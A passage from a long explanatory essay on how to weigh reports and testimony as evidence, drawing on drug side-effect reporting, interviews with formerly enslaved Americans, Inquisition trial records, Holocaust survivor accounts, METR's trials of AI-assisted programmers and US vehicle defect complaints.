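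Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children. Britain responded in 1964 by creating the Yellow Card scheme, named after the cards on which doctors reported suspected side effects to a national committee. A doctor didn't have to prove that the drug was responsible, because waiting for proof would have delayed the warnings the scheme was meant to provide. Patients have been able to report directly since 2005. The scheme brings together cases that would otherwise stay in separate surgeries, where each doctor might see only one and not suspect the drug.

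### The proportional reporting ratio

A national scheme receives too many reports for anyone to spot every pattern by reading them. One common aid is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often an effect appears among the reports on one drug with how often it appears among the reports on all other drugs. It uses four counts:

| | Reports that name the effect | Reports that do not |
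|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 39,800 |

The formula is:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) ÷ (c / (c + d))

In this example, 30 of the 1,000 reports on the drug mention the effect, or 3%. For all other drugs, 200 of 40,000 reports mention it, or 0.5%. The ratio is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6, which means the share of reports that mention the effect is six times as large for this drug as for the others.

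The 3% is a share of the 1,000 reports, not of the patients who took the drug, and people who take a drug without trouble almost never file a report. If two million people had taken this drug and every case had reached the regulator, 30 cases would be a rate of 0.0015%. The true rate would be higher if some cases went unreported, but the table doesn't show how many did.

A ratio of 6 also does not mean that the drug makes the effect six times as likely. If a newspaper writes about the effect and 60 more patients report it, the drug goes from 30 such reports out of 1,000 to 90 out of 1,060. The ratio jumps to about 17, although the drug is no more dangerous. If 2,000 patients instead report headaches, the original 30 reports are only 1% of 3,000, so the ratio falls to 2 and a real danger may escape notice. A drug for heart disease will also have many reports of heart attacks because the people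 who take it are already at higher risk of them.

Evans, Waller and Davis tested the method on Yellow Card data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (2001). They counted a combination of drug and effect as a signal if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared score of at least 4. The chi-squared score measures how poorly chance alone would explain the difference, and it is over 100 for the example above. The method produced 481 signals for 15 new drugs. On further examination, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed more investigation.

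The method found known side effects, which is encouraging because it shows that the method can find real ones. Given the 13%, a regulator shouldn't withdraw a drug merely because the ratio is high.

### Two uses of the US vaccine reports

Two US health agencies run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts reports from anyone about any health problem after a vaccination. These reports helped identify a real side effect of the COVID-19 vaccines, but people also badly misread a number from the system.

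In April 2021 Israel's health ministry and the US military were examining cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had recently received an mRNA vaccine. By mid-May, advisers to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had noticed that the cases were mostly in adolescents and young adults, more often male, and usually began within four days of the second dose. The agency's monitoring had not yet found more myocarditis than normal, but the advisers thought doctors should hear about the reports. An excess confined to young men is easy to miss in figures that combine every age group.

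Further data supported the suspicion, and US regulators added a warning to the vaccines in late June. In *Safety of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine in a Nationwide Setting* (2021), Barda and colleagues compared the health records of about 880,000 vaccinated Israelis with those of similar unvaccinated people. They estimated that the vaccine caused about 2.7 extra cases of myocarditis per 100,000 people, and that infection with the virus caused 11. The reports had shown researchers which effect to look for and in whom, and the comparison group let them estimate how many cases the vaccine caused.

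Reports of deaths were easier to misuse. In May 2021 the Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson told viewers that more than 3,000 Americans had apparently died after a COVID-19 vaccination, and contrasted this with the much smaller numbers reported after flu vaccines. But US rules required vaccine providers to report any death after a COVID-19 vaccination, whatever its cause, and the first doses had gone largely to old people. If 4% of a group of elderly people die in an ordinary year, about 770 per million will die in any given week, including the week after a vaccination. To find out whether a vaccine causes deaths, researchers must compare the number of deaths with the number expected without the vaccine, and examine individual cases for a plausible cause.

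### When "more investigation" becomes an excuse

The main objection to treating reports only as signals is that the body that receives them always has a reason to do nothing. Reports alone cannot establish a cause, however many there are, so that body can always answer that it needs more evidence. The university staff in Ahmed's interviews who heard similar complaints every year could have given that answer each time.

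The history of thalidomide supports this objection. Its manufacturer began receiving reports of nerve damage in 1959 but kept selling the drug for about two more years. Early in 1961, Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the US Food and Drug Administration, read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor who had seen nerve symptoms in four patients. She asked the company that wanted to sell the drug in America for more evidence that it was safe, and she never approved it.

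Four patients couldn't prove that thalidomide was to blame, but Kelsey didn't need proof. American law prevented the company from selling the drug until she was satisfied, so her doubts kept it off the market. In Germany it was already on sale, so the manufacturer could keep selling it while the cause was in doubt. Treating reports as signals to investigate leaves open what should happen during the investigation, and the delay harms patients if nothing changes in the meantime.

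Defenders reply that collectors can decide in advance which reports will lead to which action. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) makes this a requirement of its proposal for collecting public reports about AI systems. The body in charge must act when the combined reports meet certain conditions. According to the paper, the US vaccine system works similarly, with an unusually high frequency of reports leading to further research and a notice to the people affected.

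A temporary measure can require much weaker evidence than a permanent one. In April 2021, US agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six women developed a rare kind of blood clot, out of more than 6.8 million doses given. The agencies ended the pause ten days later, after reviewing the evidence, and added a warning. Six reports were far too few to estimate the risk reliably, but the condition was so unusual and serious that a short pause made sense.

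A benefits office could adopt similar rules. If five claimants in a month sent dated proof of a late payment, an auditor would have to check fifty randomly chosen files within two weeks. If more than three showed late payments, the office would have to correct its published figures and pay urgent claims by hand until it found the cause.

Such rules can still fail. A collector that wants to avoid trouble can set the threshold too high, or make its complaint form so tedious that few people finish it. Campaigners can send enough letters to reach a low threshold when nothing is wrong. A fixed number also suits common problems better than rare and deadly ones, for which one credible report may be enough, so the rule has to allow for severity. It also needs a deadline for the investigation and a stated consequence if the collector misses it. Most NASA alerts carry no such consequence, because the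 organisations that receive them are free to disagree or do nothing. Thresholds answer the objection only if someone other than the organisation under suspicion can enforce them.

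## The case for reading testimony through the conditions that produced it

A claimant may describe the same six-week wait differently to a newspaper, to her sister and to the official who decides her next payment. A rule that sends an auditor to check files after five letters treats every letter alike, so it misses these differences. Many historians, who usually can't question the people whose accounts they read, hold that testimony becomes usable once the reader knows who recorded it, for whom, under what pressure, and what the speaker could safely say. They would use a letter thanking the office for its patience, or a petition to a communist official that praises the Party before mentioning a leaking roof, but they wouldn't treat the thanks or praise as a measure of satisfaction.

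### What a source reveals without meaning to

The medievalist Marc Bloch set out much of this approach in *The Historian's Craft*, unfinished at his death in 1944. He separated evidence that people produce to inform others, such as chronicles and memoirs, from evidence they leave behind unintentionally. According to Carlo Ginzburg's *Unintentional Revelations* (2016), Bloch thought the growing use of unintentional evidence was the greatest achievement of recent centuries of historical research. Bloch doubted that narratives written at the time of the events deserved their privileged position, and he recommended also using ruins, inscriptions and place names as evidence (Understanding Society's *Marc Bloch's philosophy of history* (2020)).

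Bloch added that historians had learned to read even chronicles and memoirs for things their authors never meant to convey. One of his examples was the biographies of medieval saints. Historians can learn nothing reliable about the saint from most of them, but they can learn a great deal about how people lived and thought when the biographer was writing.

The British historian Arthur Marwick called the two kinds "witting" and "unwitting" testimony. He pointed out that these words describe the author, not the document (*Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony*). A single sentence can therefore contain both. Suppose a claimant writes, "I rang eleven times before anybody told me a form was missing." She means to complain about the telephone line, but she also reveals that the office doesn't write to people when their files are incomplete, which she may have assumed everyone knew.

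People have little reason to slant a detail that they don't think matters, so unwitting testimony is harder to fake. But the reader has to infer what it means and can be wrong. Perhaps the office did write, but the letter went to her old address.

### The interviews with formerly enslaved people

Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a New Deal programme that employed out-of-work writers, interviewed more than 2,000 Americans born into slavery. A few states started on their own. In Florida, a unit of Black writers that included the novelist Zora Neale Hurston interviewed many former slaves in 1936. The results impressed the national office, which told the other Southern and border states to do the same in April 1937, according to the Library of Congress' *The WPA and the Slave Narrative Collection*.

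The folklorist John Lomax, who directed the work, told interviewers not to take sides or censor anything. But once the national office took over, nearly all the interviewers were white. Officials had already noticed that Black interviewers in Georgia seemed to gain better insight, yet Lomax made no special effort to use them. Some white interviewers came from families that had owned slaves, occasionally including the people they were interviewing. Others belonged to the United Daughters of the Confederacy, which promoted a flattering view of the slaveholding South.

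The interviewees were old, most were very poor, and they lived under racial segregation enforced by violence. Many thought the interviewer might help them get a pension. Israel Massie, a minister in Virginia, said he told white people nothing because he was afraid of making enemies. Martin Jackson, in Texas, said that "lots of old slaves closes the door before they tell the truth". *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin* (Kambhampati, 2018) quotes both men.

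Interviewers then wrote up what they had heard, usually from notes, and editors revised it. The Georgia interviewer J. Ralph Jones cut 1,700 words from his interview with Washington B. Allen, including passages on slave auctions, overwork and whippings, but kept the references to kind treatment (Woods, *Slave Narratives and the Civil War*). Historians know this because earlier drafts survived in state archives. Drafts from Mississippi show that editors also added dialect to later versions, apparently to match their idea of how an old Black person ought to talk (Facing South's *Oral History of Slavery*).

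Scholars disagree about Lomax's own influence. Norman Yetman, who wrote the Library of Congress's account and published a hundred of the interviews in full in 1970, thinks that Lomax's racial views had no appreciable effect. The historian Catherine Stewart found that in 1937 Lomax steered interviewers towards folk tales and the small incidents of farm life, and away from what people thought of slavery (Slate's *Is the Greatest Collection of Slave Narratives Tainted by Racism?* (2016)). These findings are compatible, because an editor can change a collection by changing the questions, even without altering any of the answers.

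The Library of Congress received the interviews in bound volumes in 1941, but few historians used them for three decades. The collection ran to more than 10,000 unindexed pages in a rare book room, and nobody published all of it until 1972. Historians also distrusted old people's memories. Woods notes that most historians in the early twentieth century had already rejected former slaves' published memoirs as biased, yet they readily used slaveholders' writings and largely accepted their benign picture of slavery. A commitment to objectivity doesn't explain why they treated the two groups' accounts so differently.

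### One woman, two interviews

Susan Hamlin, a woman of about a hundred who lived in Charleston, spoke to two of the project's interviewers, one white and one Black. History Matters, a website for history teachers, publishes both transcripts.

In History Matters' *Interview with Ex-Slave*, Hamlin, a formerly enslaved woman, believed that her white interviewer came from the welfare office, and the interviewer did not correct her. When Hamlin said that her master, Edward Fuller, had kept the seven dollars a month she earned minding other people's children, the interviewer asked, "Don't you think that was fair?" Hamlin said that of course it was. She described Fuller as a good Christian man, and said that he once told her mother to find shoes for her on a cold day and that the children screamed with grief when he died.

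Hamlin told the Black interviewer about a washerwoman called Clory, who threw their pregnant mistress out of the laundry and was whipped until there "wusn't a white spot on her body". Hamlin also said that she had seen women hung from ceilings and beaten to death, and that people screamed day and night as their relatives were taken away and sold (History Matters' *Ex-Slave 101 Years of Age*).

We can't simply discard the first interview and believe the second. Hamlin told the white interviewer that a man from the government had come a month earlier and kept asking whether white people did this or that, and that she wouldn't let anybody lie about Fuller. That man was probably the Black interviewer, so he may have asked leading questions too. Hamlin may also have sincerely thought Fuller was a good master while hating much of what happened in his house.

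The two transcripts agree that Fuller was president of a bank, that the house on St Philip Street was still standing with its cisterns, that Hamlin's mother had three boys and three girls, and that the household moved to Aiken during the war. Neither interviewer had a stake in these details. In both transcripts, Hamlin also says that Fuller did not like to sell people, or did not do it.

Even the reassuring interview contains evidence against the picture it gives of slavery. Hamlin told the white interviewer how a master would ask for a baby to be dressed and then sell it, usually while the mother was out. A commentary in History Matters' *Interview with Ex-Slave* raises the question of how she knew this in such detail if Fuller sold nobody. She could have heard it from neighbours, but her account still shows that she knew about such sales.

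### How the mix of interviewers changes the total

One woman's interviews can't show how often this happened. In *Slavery Remembered*, the historian Paul Escott coded the answers in each of the nearly 2,400 narratives so that he could count them. Among people who spoke to white interviewers, 72% rated their food under slavery as good, compared with 46% of those who spoke to Black interviewers. Only 26% of the first group spoke unfavourably of their former masters, while 39% of the second did.

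Anyone who combines the two groups gets a figure that depends on who did the interviewing. If white interviewers conducted a share *w* of the interviews, then

share calling the food good = 72% × w + 46% × (1 − w)

Kambhampati puts the white share at roughly 1,900 of 2,358 interviews, or about 80%. The table shows the totals Escott's percentages would give with that mix and two others, assuming for simplicity that everyone answered both questions.

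| Interviews by white interviewers | Called their food good | Spoke unfavourably of former masters |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 29% |
| 50% | 59% | 33% |
| 20% | 51% | 36% |

The share reporting good food falls from two-thirds in the top row to half in the bottom row, though people's diets in the 1850s are the same in both. More interviews would not help, because even ten thousand with the same mix would give 67% again, only with a smaller margin of error.

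In 1998 the North Carolina branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, challenged a community college course that made this kind of mistake. The teachers, local members of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, had used the interviews to argue that 70% of slaves were satisfied with their lives. The Library of Congress' *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection* recounts the dispute.

Escott's comparison has weaknesses. He ran no significance tests, according to Kambhampati. He also included interviews that Fisk University, a Black university in Nashville, had collected earlier, so part of the gap could come from differences between the projects. Black interviewers also worked mainly in certain states, where slavery may have been different from slavery elsewhere.

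Kambhampati tried to address the last problem by counting words in 1,463 interviews, first across all states and then in Arkansas alone. Forms of the word "whip" appeared 1.15 times per interview when the interviewer was Black and 0.41 times when the interviewer was white. In Arkansas the gap was wider, at 2.46 against 0.29. Interviews by Black interviewers were about 38% longer overall, which explains some but not most of the difference.

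The Arkansas result makes it unlikely that geography explains everything. But one writer there, Irene Robertson, interviewed 286 people, so the habits of a single interviewer could have moved the state's averages considerably. Kambhampati also acknowledges that white interviewers may have written down less of what they heard. People may have kept quiet about whippings, or interviewers may have left them out. The effect is much the same for a reader who wants to learn about slavery, but someone planning new interviews would need to know which happened.

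We can't take the 46% figure as the truth about the food either. Some people may have exaggerated hardship to a sympathetic listener, and others may have feared that a Black government employee would tell his white superiors what they said. The comparison shows that the listener affected people's answers, and in which direction, but not what they would have said with no listener to worry about.

### Whether historians should use the interviews at all

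The historian John Blassingame left the interviews out of *The Slave Community*, his study of plantation life, because he feared they would lead "almost inevitably" to a picture of mutual love between masters and slaves. According to Woods, he objected that elderly people were recalling events from about seventy years before, and that most had been children or teenagers at emancipation and might have escaped the worst abuse. *Sambo and the Slave Narratives* reports that only 16% had reached the age of 21 by 1865. Blassingame also argued that people who lived into their eighties and nineties might have been treated unusually well early in life, and that far too many of the interviews came from Arkansas and far too few from Mississippi. He objected to the white interviewers, their leading questions and the edited transcripts, and concluded that the collection revealed more about segregation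 than about slavery.

David Henige, a historian who wrote a handbook on oral history, called the project "largely an opportunity lost". He thought the interviews could be relied on only for childhood, genealogy, some aspects of family life, and some accidental insights into how memory and interviews work.

Yetman replied that the distortion in an interview varies with what the researcher asks. Asking a Black speaker in 1937 whether a master was kind put her in danger, while asking how many brothers she had usually did not. Herman Lantz analysed what speakers said about their families and found no evidence that the interviewer's race affected the overall reporting of family relationships. Yetman would use plantation accounts to find out whether slavery was profitable, and the interviews to find out how enslaved people saw it. He thought ignoring the interviews was riskier than using them.

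The historian C. Vann Woodward replied instead that anyone who rejected the interviews for bias would also have to reject most newspapers, diaries, letters and speeches. Blassingame preferred the autobiographies that former slaves published in the nineteenth century, but white abolitionists had shaped some of those for Northern readers. Most of the writers had also escaped, so they were more likely than other slaves to be young, male, skilled and from the states nearest the North.

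Yetman's reply is stronger than Woodward's. That every source has some bias doesn't show that this one is good enough for a particular purpose. Lantz's result does show, at least for one subject, that the interviewer's race made no detectable difference. But historians can't learn about the people who weren't interviewed by comparing interviewers, and the project reached fewer than 2% of the former slaves then living, mostly those near its offices in cities.

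Historians have also learned to ask what people meant by their praise. Most of those interviewed said they had a good master, but The New York Review of Books notes that some meant only that he didn't break up families, or that he seldom whipped anyone. A claimant who gives the benefits office four stars out of five may likewise be comparing it with an office that lost her file.

Stewart takes this kind of reading further. James Bolton told a white interviewer in Georgia that his master never drew blood, blamed the whippings on laziness and stolen chickens, and mentioned in passing how badly that master could burn people with the lash. Stewart argues that speakers like Bolton told the truth through humour and stereotypes that a white listener would enjoy. She also reads a Florida woman's story about asking a white ghost to stop following her as a comment on the white interviewer in her house.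 That reading is clever but much harder to test than the one of Bolton, whose remark about the lash is in the transcript whatever he intended by the joke.

Physical evidence can sometimes settle a doubt about testimony. Henrietta King told Roscoe Lewis, who led Virginia's Black writers, that when she was eight or nine her mistress had held her head under a rocking chair and whipped her for taking some sweets, crushing her jaw. The white state director thought this a gross exaggeration. She visited King, found her face exactly as Lewis had described it, and heard the same story almost word for word. In this case, the account King gave a Black interviewer held up when she repeated it to a sceptical white official.

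### Answers the inquisitors did not expect

In slavery interviews, historians can compare what people told different listeners. In Inquisition records, the only kind of listener is usually a judge with the power to punish, but Ginzburg still found a way to learn about peasants' beliefs from these records.

In about 1963 Carlo Ginzburg came across a four-page document in the State Archive of Venice in which an inquisitor questioned a young peasant. He noticed the deep gap between the Inquisition's assumptions and the defendant's answers (Scroll.in's *My questions were affected by fiction*). The peasant was one of the *benandanti*, or "good walkers", of Friuli in north-eastern Italy, who said that they went out in spirit, armed with branches of fennel, to fight for the fertility of the fields. Inquisitors expected to hear about the devil and the witches' sabbath, so they took these answers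 for absurdities or lies.

The Balzan Foundation (2022) explains why Ginzburg valued the mismatch between inquisitors' questions and defendants' answers. When an inquisitor asks about the sabbath and the defendant describes one, the inquisitor may simply be getting his own idea back. A frightened defendant would be likely to give that answer whether or not he believed it, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. But a defendant who mentions fennel could hardly have got the idea from an inquisitor who had never heard of it. It must have come from somewhere else, which Ginzburg argued was a deep layer of peasant culture.

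The later trials support him. Over about fifty years of questions and threats, the *benandanti* gradually changed their story, until the standard sabbath had replaced most of the fennel and the battles. Because the earlier records survive, Ginzburg could see how the court had produced the evidence it was looking for. A historian with only the last confessions might conclude that the inquisitors had been right all along.

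He later wrote about a miller who told inquisitors that the world had begun like a cheese, with angels appearing in it as worms do. The miller gave unexpected answers and also tried to win the inquisitors over (Los Angeles Times' *He Prefers Commoners to Kings*). This was ruinous as a defence, which is one reason to think he meant what he said.

Critics object that the trial record is still the judge's account. The inquisitor chose whom to arrest and what to ask, and a court notary decided which words to write down. The essay *Becoming Ethnographic* (2009) argues that historians such as Ginzburg base their authority on having been in these archives, as anthropologists base theirs on having lived in a village, and treat the archive as a "good native-informant". This is a fair warning about tone, because a historian can come to feel that he has heard peasants speak when he has read an official's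 notes on people who feared punishment. Ginzburg was also not a neutral reader, and Wesche Lira, in *Carlos Ginzburg's Historiographic Battle*, places him on the side of the persecuted.

The objection limits what the trials can show, but it doesn't defeat the argument about mismatch, because a biased notary had little reason to invent fennel. The trials can show that some peasants told stories the court had not supplied, but not how many others believed them, and certainly not that anyone's spirit left his bed. The method also works only when testimony departs from what the court expected. A defendant who really did believe in the sabbath would give the answer the inquisitor wanted, and a historian couldn't tell his confession from a forced one.

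An auditor can apply the same test to a survey. If a questionnaire asks whether staff were polite and a dozen people write in the margin that their payments stop whenever they report a change of address, the questions didn't suggest that complaint.

### Survivors of the Starachowice camps

Time can change testimony even when nobody is threatening the speaker. The Holocaust historian Christopher Browning studied this problem in *Remembering Survival* (2010), a book about the labour camps at Starachowice, Poland, where Jewish prisoners worked for a German arms manufacturer from 1942 to 1944. Few German documents about the camps survive, so Browning relied mainly on survivors' testimony, including evidence that a Hamburg court had dismissed in 1972 when it acquitted the town's wartime police chief.

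Browning gathered 292 survivor accounts. Some people had spoken within a few years of the war, others to German investigators in the 1960s, and others on videotape in the 1980s and 1990s. He grouped the accounts by event and compared early ones with late ones. He did not automatically prefer the most vivid version or the one most people repeated.

The survivors' accounts agreed on much, including how families had bought work permits in the hope of avoiding deportation, which guards were the most murderous, and how prisoners tried to break out shortly before the Germans closed the camps. They disagreed about dates and numbers, unsurprisingly, since the prisoners had no calendars. Browning found the survivors' memories more stable over the decades than he had expected.

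Browning also found a clear error in some survivors' accounts. The Germans sent the prisoners to Auschwitz-Birkenau in July 1944, and some survivors later described a selection on arrival by Josef Mengele, the camp's most notorious doctor. Browning concluded that this transport had entered the camp without the usual selection. By the time these survivors spoke, books and films had made Mengele on the ramp the best-known image of arriving at Auschwitz, and it had apparently entered their memories. When witnesses have absorbed the same image, their agreement about it is not independent confirmation. On this point, Browning distrusted the part of a story that everybody already knew and gave more weight to local details that no film had shown.

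A later account is sometimes better than an earlier one. On the train to Auschwitz, some prisoners killed others who had held privileged positions in their previous camp. Survivors knew about the killings but were slow to discuss them with outsiders, and some spoke openly only decades later. By then they had less to fear from telling the truth, although their memories had had more time to fade.

### Applying the historians' methods to new reports

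Suppose the benefits office has its own staff ring claimants, and 80% say they are satisfied. An advice charity asks the same question, and 50% say they are. Claimants awaiting a payment have a reason to sound content when the office rings, and those who want the charity's help with an appeal have a reason to sound dissatisfied. A historian would therefore not average the two figures, or assume that the charity's must be right because it is worse.

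She would start with what claimants told both callers. If they gave the same dates for their applications and payments, those dates are probably accurate, even though the opinions differ. She would then look for remarks that neither caller had prompted and admissions that could have harmed the speaker. If newspapers had covered a scandal at the office, she would separate accounts given before the story from those given after it, though the publicity may have made some claimants bold enough to speak.

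Readers can't judge how testimony was produced if the collector keeps only a score. They can judge Hamlin's remark about her wages because the interviewer wrote down the question, and they know what Jones cut from Allen's interview because somebody kept the draft. An office that wants to use its interviews later should keep the exact questions, the caller's identity and the first version of each answer.

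The main danger in this approach is that a determined reader can make testimony support any conclusion. If a reader attributes all praise to fear and treats all criticism as candid, nothing a claimant says could count in the office's favour. A reader with the opposite sympathies could dismiss every complaint as a bid for compensation. Before explaining an answer away, a reader should be able to name some independent sign of pressure, such as a difference between interviewers or a change between drafts, and say what answer would have supported the opposite conclusion.

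Unlike historians, people who collect new reports can assign interviewers at random. Nobody assigned the former slaves to Black or white interviewers at random, so scholars still argue about how much of Escott's gap came from the interviewer. The benefits office and the charity could draw up one list of claimants and randomly assign each claimant to one of the two callers. Any difference between the two sets of answers that is too large to be chance would then come from the caller. But the experiment would miss pressures that affect answers to both callers. If claimants suspect that the office will eventually see everything they say, they will be equally guarded with both, and the two surveys will agree.

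## The case for putting measured outcomes above reports

Random assignment can reveal that claimants answer the office and the charity differently. But people who put measured outcomes first worry that even a candid claimant may be wrong about what the office did for her. She never sees what would have happened without it. If she finds a flat soon after meeting a housing adviser, she will naturally thank him, though she might have found it anyway.

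The best evidence for putting outcomes first comes from cases where honest, experienced people were confident about a system and were wrong.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reported a trial run by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. In nearly every case, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that job. The programmers had defined the jobs before the flip, so the two sets differed only by chance.

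The researchers wanted to know the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

In one study, programmers took an estimated 19% longer to do a job with AI than without it, after adjusting for how hard each job was. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside economists predicted a 39% reduction, and outside machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

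The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few programmers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, so the true figure could be close to zero. But the time saving the programmers believed in is far outside that range.

The trial depended on reports too, because the researchers used the programmers' own records of how long they had spent on each job. The programmers couldn't say how long the same job would have taken under the other condition, so the researchers used random assignment to supply that comparison.

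The 19% figure is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on code they already knew very well, and the paper noted that later models might speed up the same people. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and group | Programmers | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
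| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

In its February update, METR (2026) called the new data an unreliable guide to AI's effect. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had made the problem worse by cutting the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. One avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. The trial was missing the people and jobs with the most to gain from AI, so its estimates were probably too low. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each job had taken.

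METR believes that programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much. It is looking at running shorter and better-paid experiments, giving everyone fixed tasks, and assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI.

The second trial weakens the case that AI slows programmers down, but it doesn't show that they judge their own speed well. Still, the evidence that they misjudge it is thin. When METR published a survey of 349 technical workers in May, it said that only the first trial had compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group surveyed. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate, though it may have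 made them too pessimistic.

### Drivers who were sure they were braking

The programmers were wrong about how the same job would have gone if they had done it the other way. People can also be wrong about what their own bodies did a moment ago.

In the 1980s, hundreds of American drivers, many of them in the Audi 5000, reported that their car had shot forward from a standstill while they were pressing the brake. The Silver Book, a 1989 study sponsored by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concluded that if investigators found no fault in the throttle or cruise control, the driver had most probably pressed the accelerator by mistake. A driver who takes the accelerator for the brake will push harder when the car speeds up, and will remember this as the brakes failing.

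Twenty years later the same dispute arose over Toyotas, which by then had electronic throttles. Drivers and some expert witnesses suspected a fault in the electronics. NHTSA asked NASA's engineers to look for one, and published a report that the National Academies call the agency's most comprehensive on the subject since the Silver Book.

NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) analysed 3,054 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas over about ten years. Drivers filed 71% of them after October 2009, when Toyota announced a recall following a crash near San Diego that killed four people. During the publicity of early 2010, a quarter of the complaints described events more than a year old. Complaints about other manufacturers' cars rose too. NHTSA received 11 complaints linking a death to sudden acceleration in a Toyota in the ten years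 before the recall, and 39 in the five months after it. Of the 75 fatal incidents reported by the end of 2010, 22 involved cars without an electronic throttle.

Most of the incidents began when the car was stationary or moving slowly, often as the driver was parking. Many of these drivers said that the engine had raced and the brakes had done nothing. NHTSA's tests showed that working brakes could hold the car even at full throttle, and its inspectors found no brake faults in the cars afterwards. If the drivers were right, the throttle and brakes must have failed together and then recovered without leaving a trace. In 2010 NHTSA inspected cars from recent incidents, including the recorders that store data from the last few seconds before a crash. The drivers had pressed the accelerator, and had braked only in the last second or so or not at all. The one exception was a driver whose accelerator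 pedal had been trapped.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) found no electronic cause of large throttle openings, according to NHTSA's summary. Two faults could in theory combine to open the throttle, but NASA's engineers found no evidence that this had happened on the road.

Other drivers in the same files were right. In some Toyotas, a loose floor mat could trap the accelerator after the driver pressed it hard, for instance to overtake. These incidents began at high speed, and some lasted a minute or more. Drivers who pumped the brakes used up the vacuum that helps them press the brake pedal. Investigators found brake pads damaged by heat, as they would expect after miles of braking against an open throttle. A second defect could make the accelerator pedal stick. Toyota recalled more than seven million vehicles because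 of the two defects.

The number of complaints about Toyota's cars was a poor guide to which defects were real. Toyota recalled 2.3 million vehicles for sticking accelerator pedals, yet NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, could identify only one complaint that it believed described that fault. Thousands of people had complained about sudden surges at low speed, for which NHTSA found no defect in the car.

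An auditor should ask how well a speaker could observe what she describes, even when she is describing her own actions. A claimant who says she waited six weeks had all that time to notice, and she can check her account against a calendar and a bank statement. A driver's account of pressing the brake is less secure, though it also describes personal experience. The driver had only a second or two to notice, in a panic and with both feet out of sight.

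### The ignition switch that complainers identified

Drivers correctly diagnosed a defect in General Motors cars that the regulator would have missed if it had ignored them because of the Toyota case. The ignition switch in several of GM's small cars could slip out of the "run" position. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the air bags might not inflate in a crash. GM started recalling the cars in February 2014, and by June 2015 its compensation fund had accepted 114 claims for deaths.

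The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes complaints that NHTSA had received. In September 2003, the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had cut out three times when a knee touched the keys, twice at 65 miles an hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under "unknown or other" and headlight switches. In June 2005, the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, in which she wrote, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one." A service manager had reproduced the fault by touching her key ring with his knee.

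Complaints like hers helped a state trooper work out the rest. After a fatal Cobalt crash in Wisconsin, he searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts switching off while moving, three of which mentioned a knee or leg. He concluded in February 2007 that the switch had probably slipped and prevented the air bags from inflating. The car's data recorder also showed the ignition in the "accessory" position. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the documents that year, but neither noted the connection.

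NHTSA failed to act partly because its staff treated the number of complaints as a measure of how often air bags failed. In 2007 a staff member proposed investigating air bags that had not inflated in the Cobalt and the Ion, and linked the problem to four deaths. An air bag specialist argued against it because people complained about these air bags about as often as they did for similar cars. When a colleague raised the matter again in 2010, the specialist found that the rate of complaints had fallen, and they dropped it. The count also left out drivers whose engines had stalled, because staff and manufacturers had filed those reports under headings such as engine, electrical system or steering.

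NHTSA also had too few people to read complaints. By 2014 it was receiving about 330 each working day, and one employee, who spent half his day on other duties, decided within seconds whether to pass each one on. From about the start of 2013 until the recall, he passed on 27 of the 926 complaints about the affected cars.

The recorder data was right both times, supporting the complaint in Wisconsin and contradicting the Toyota drivers. But nobody at NHTSA was looking for a slipping switch, and the trooper looked because of complaints. The GM complaints were also better evidence from the start. They described a mechanism that anyone could test with a knee and a key ring, while the low-speed Toyota complaints described a double failure that nobody could reproduce. NHTSA's screeners could have told the two apart from the text alone.

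### Advice that people like

Surveys and ratings usually measure whether people approve of what they received, and people can approve of something that makes them worse off, even when they know what happened.

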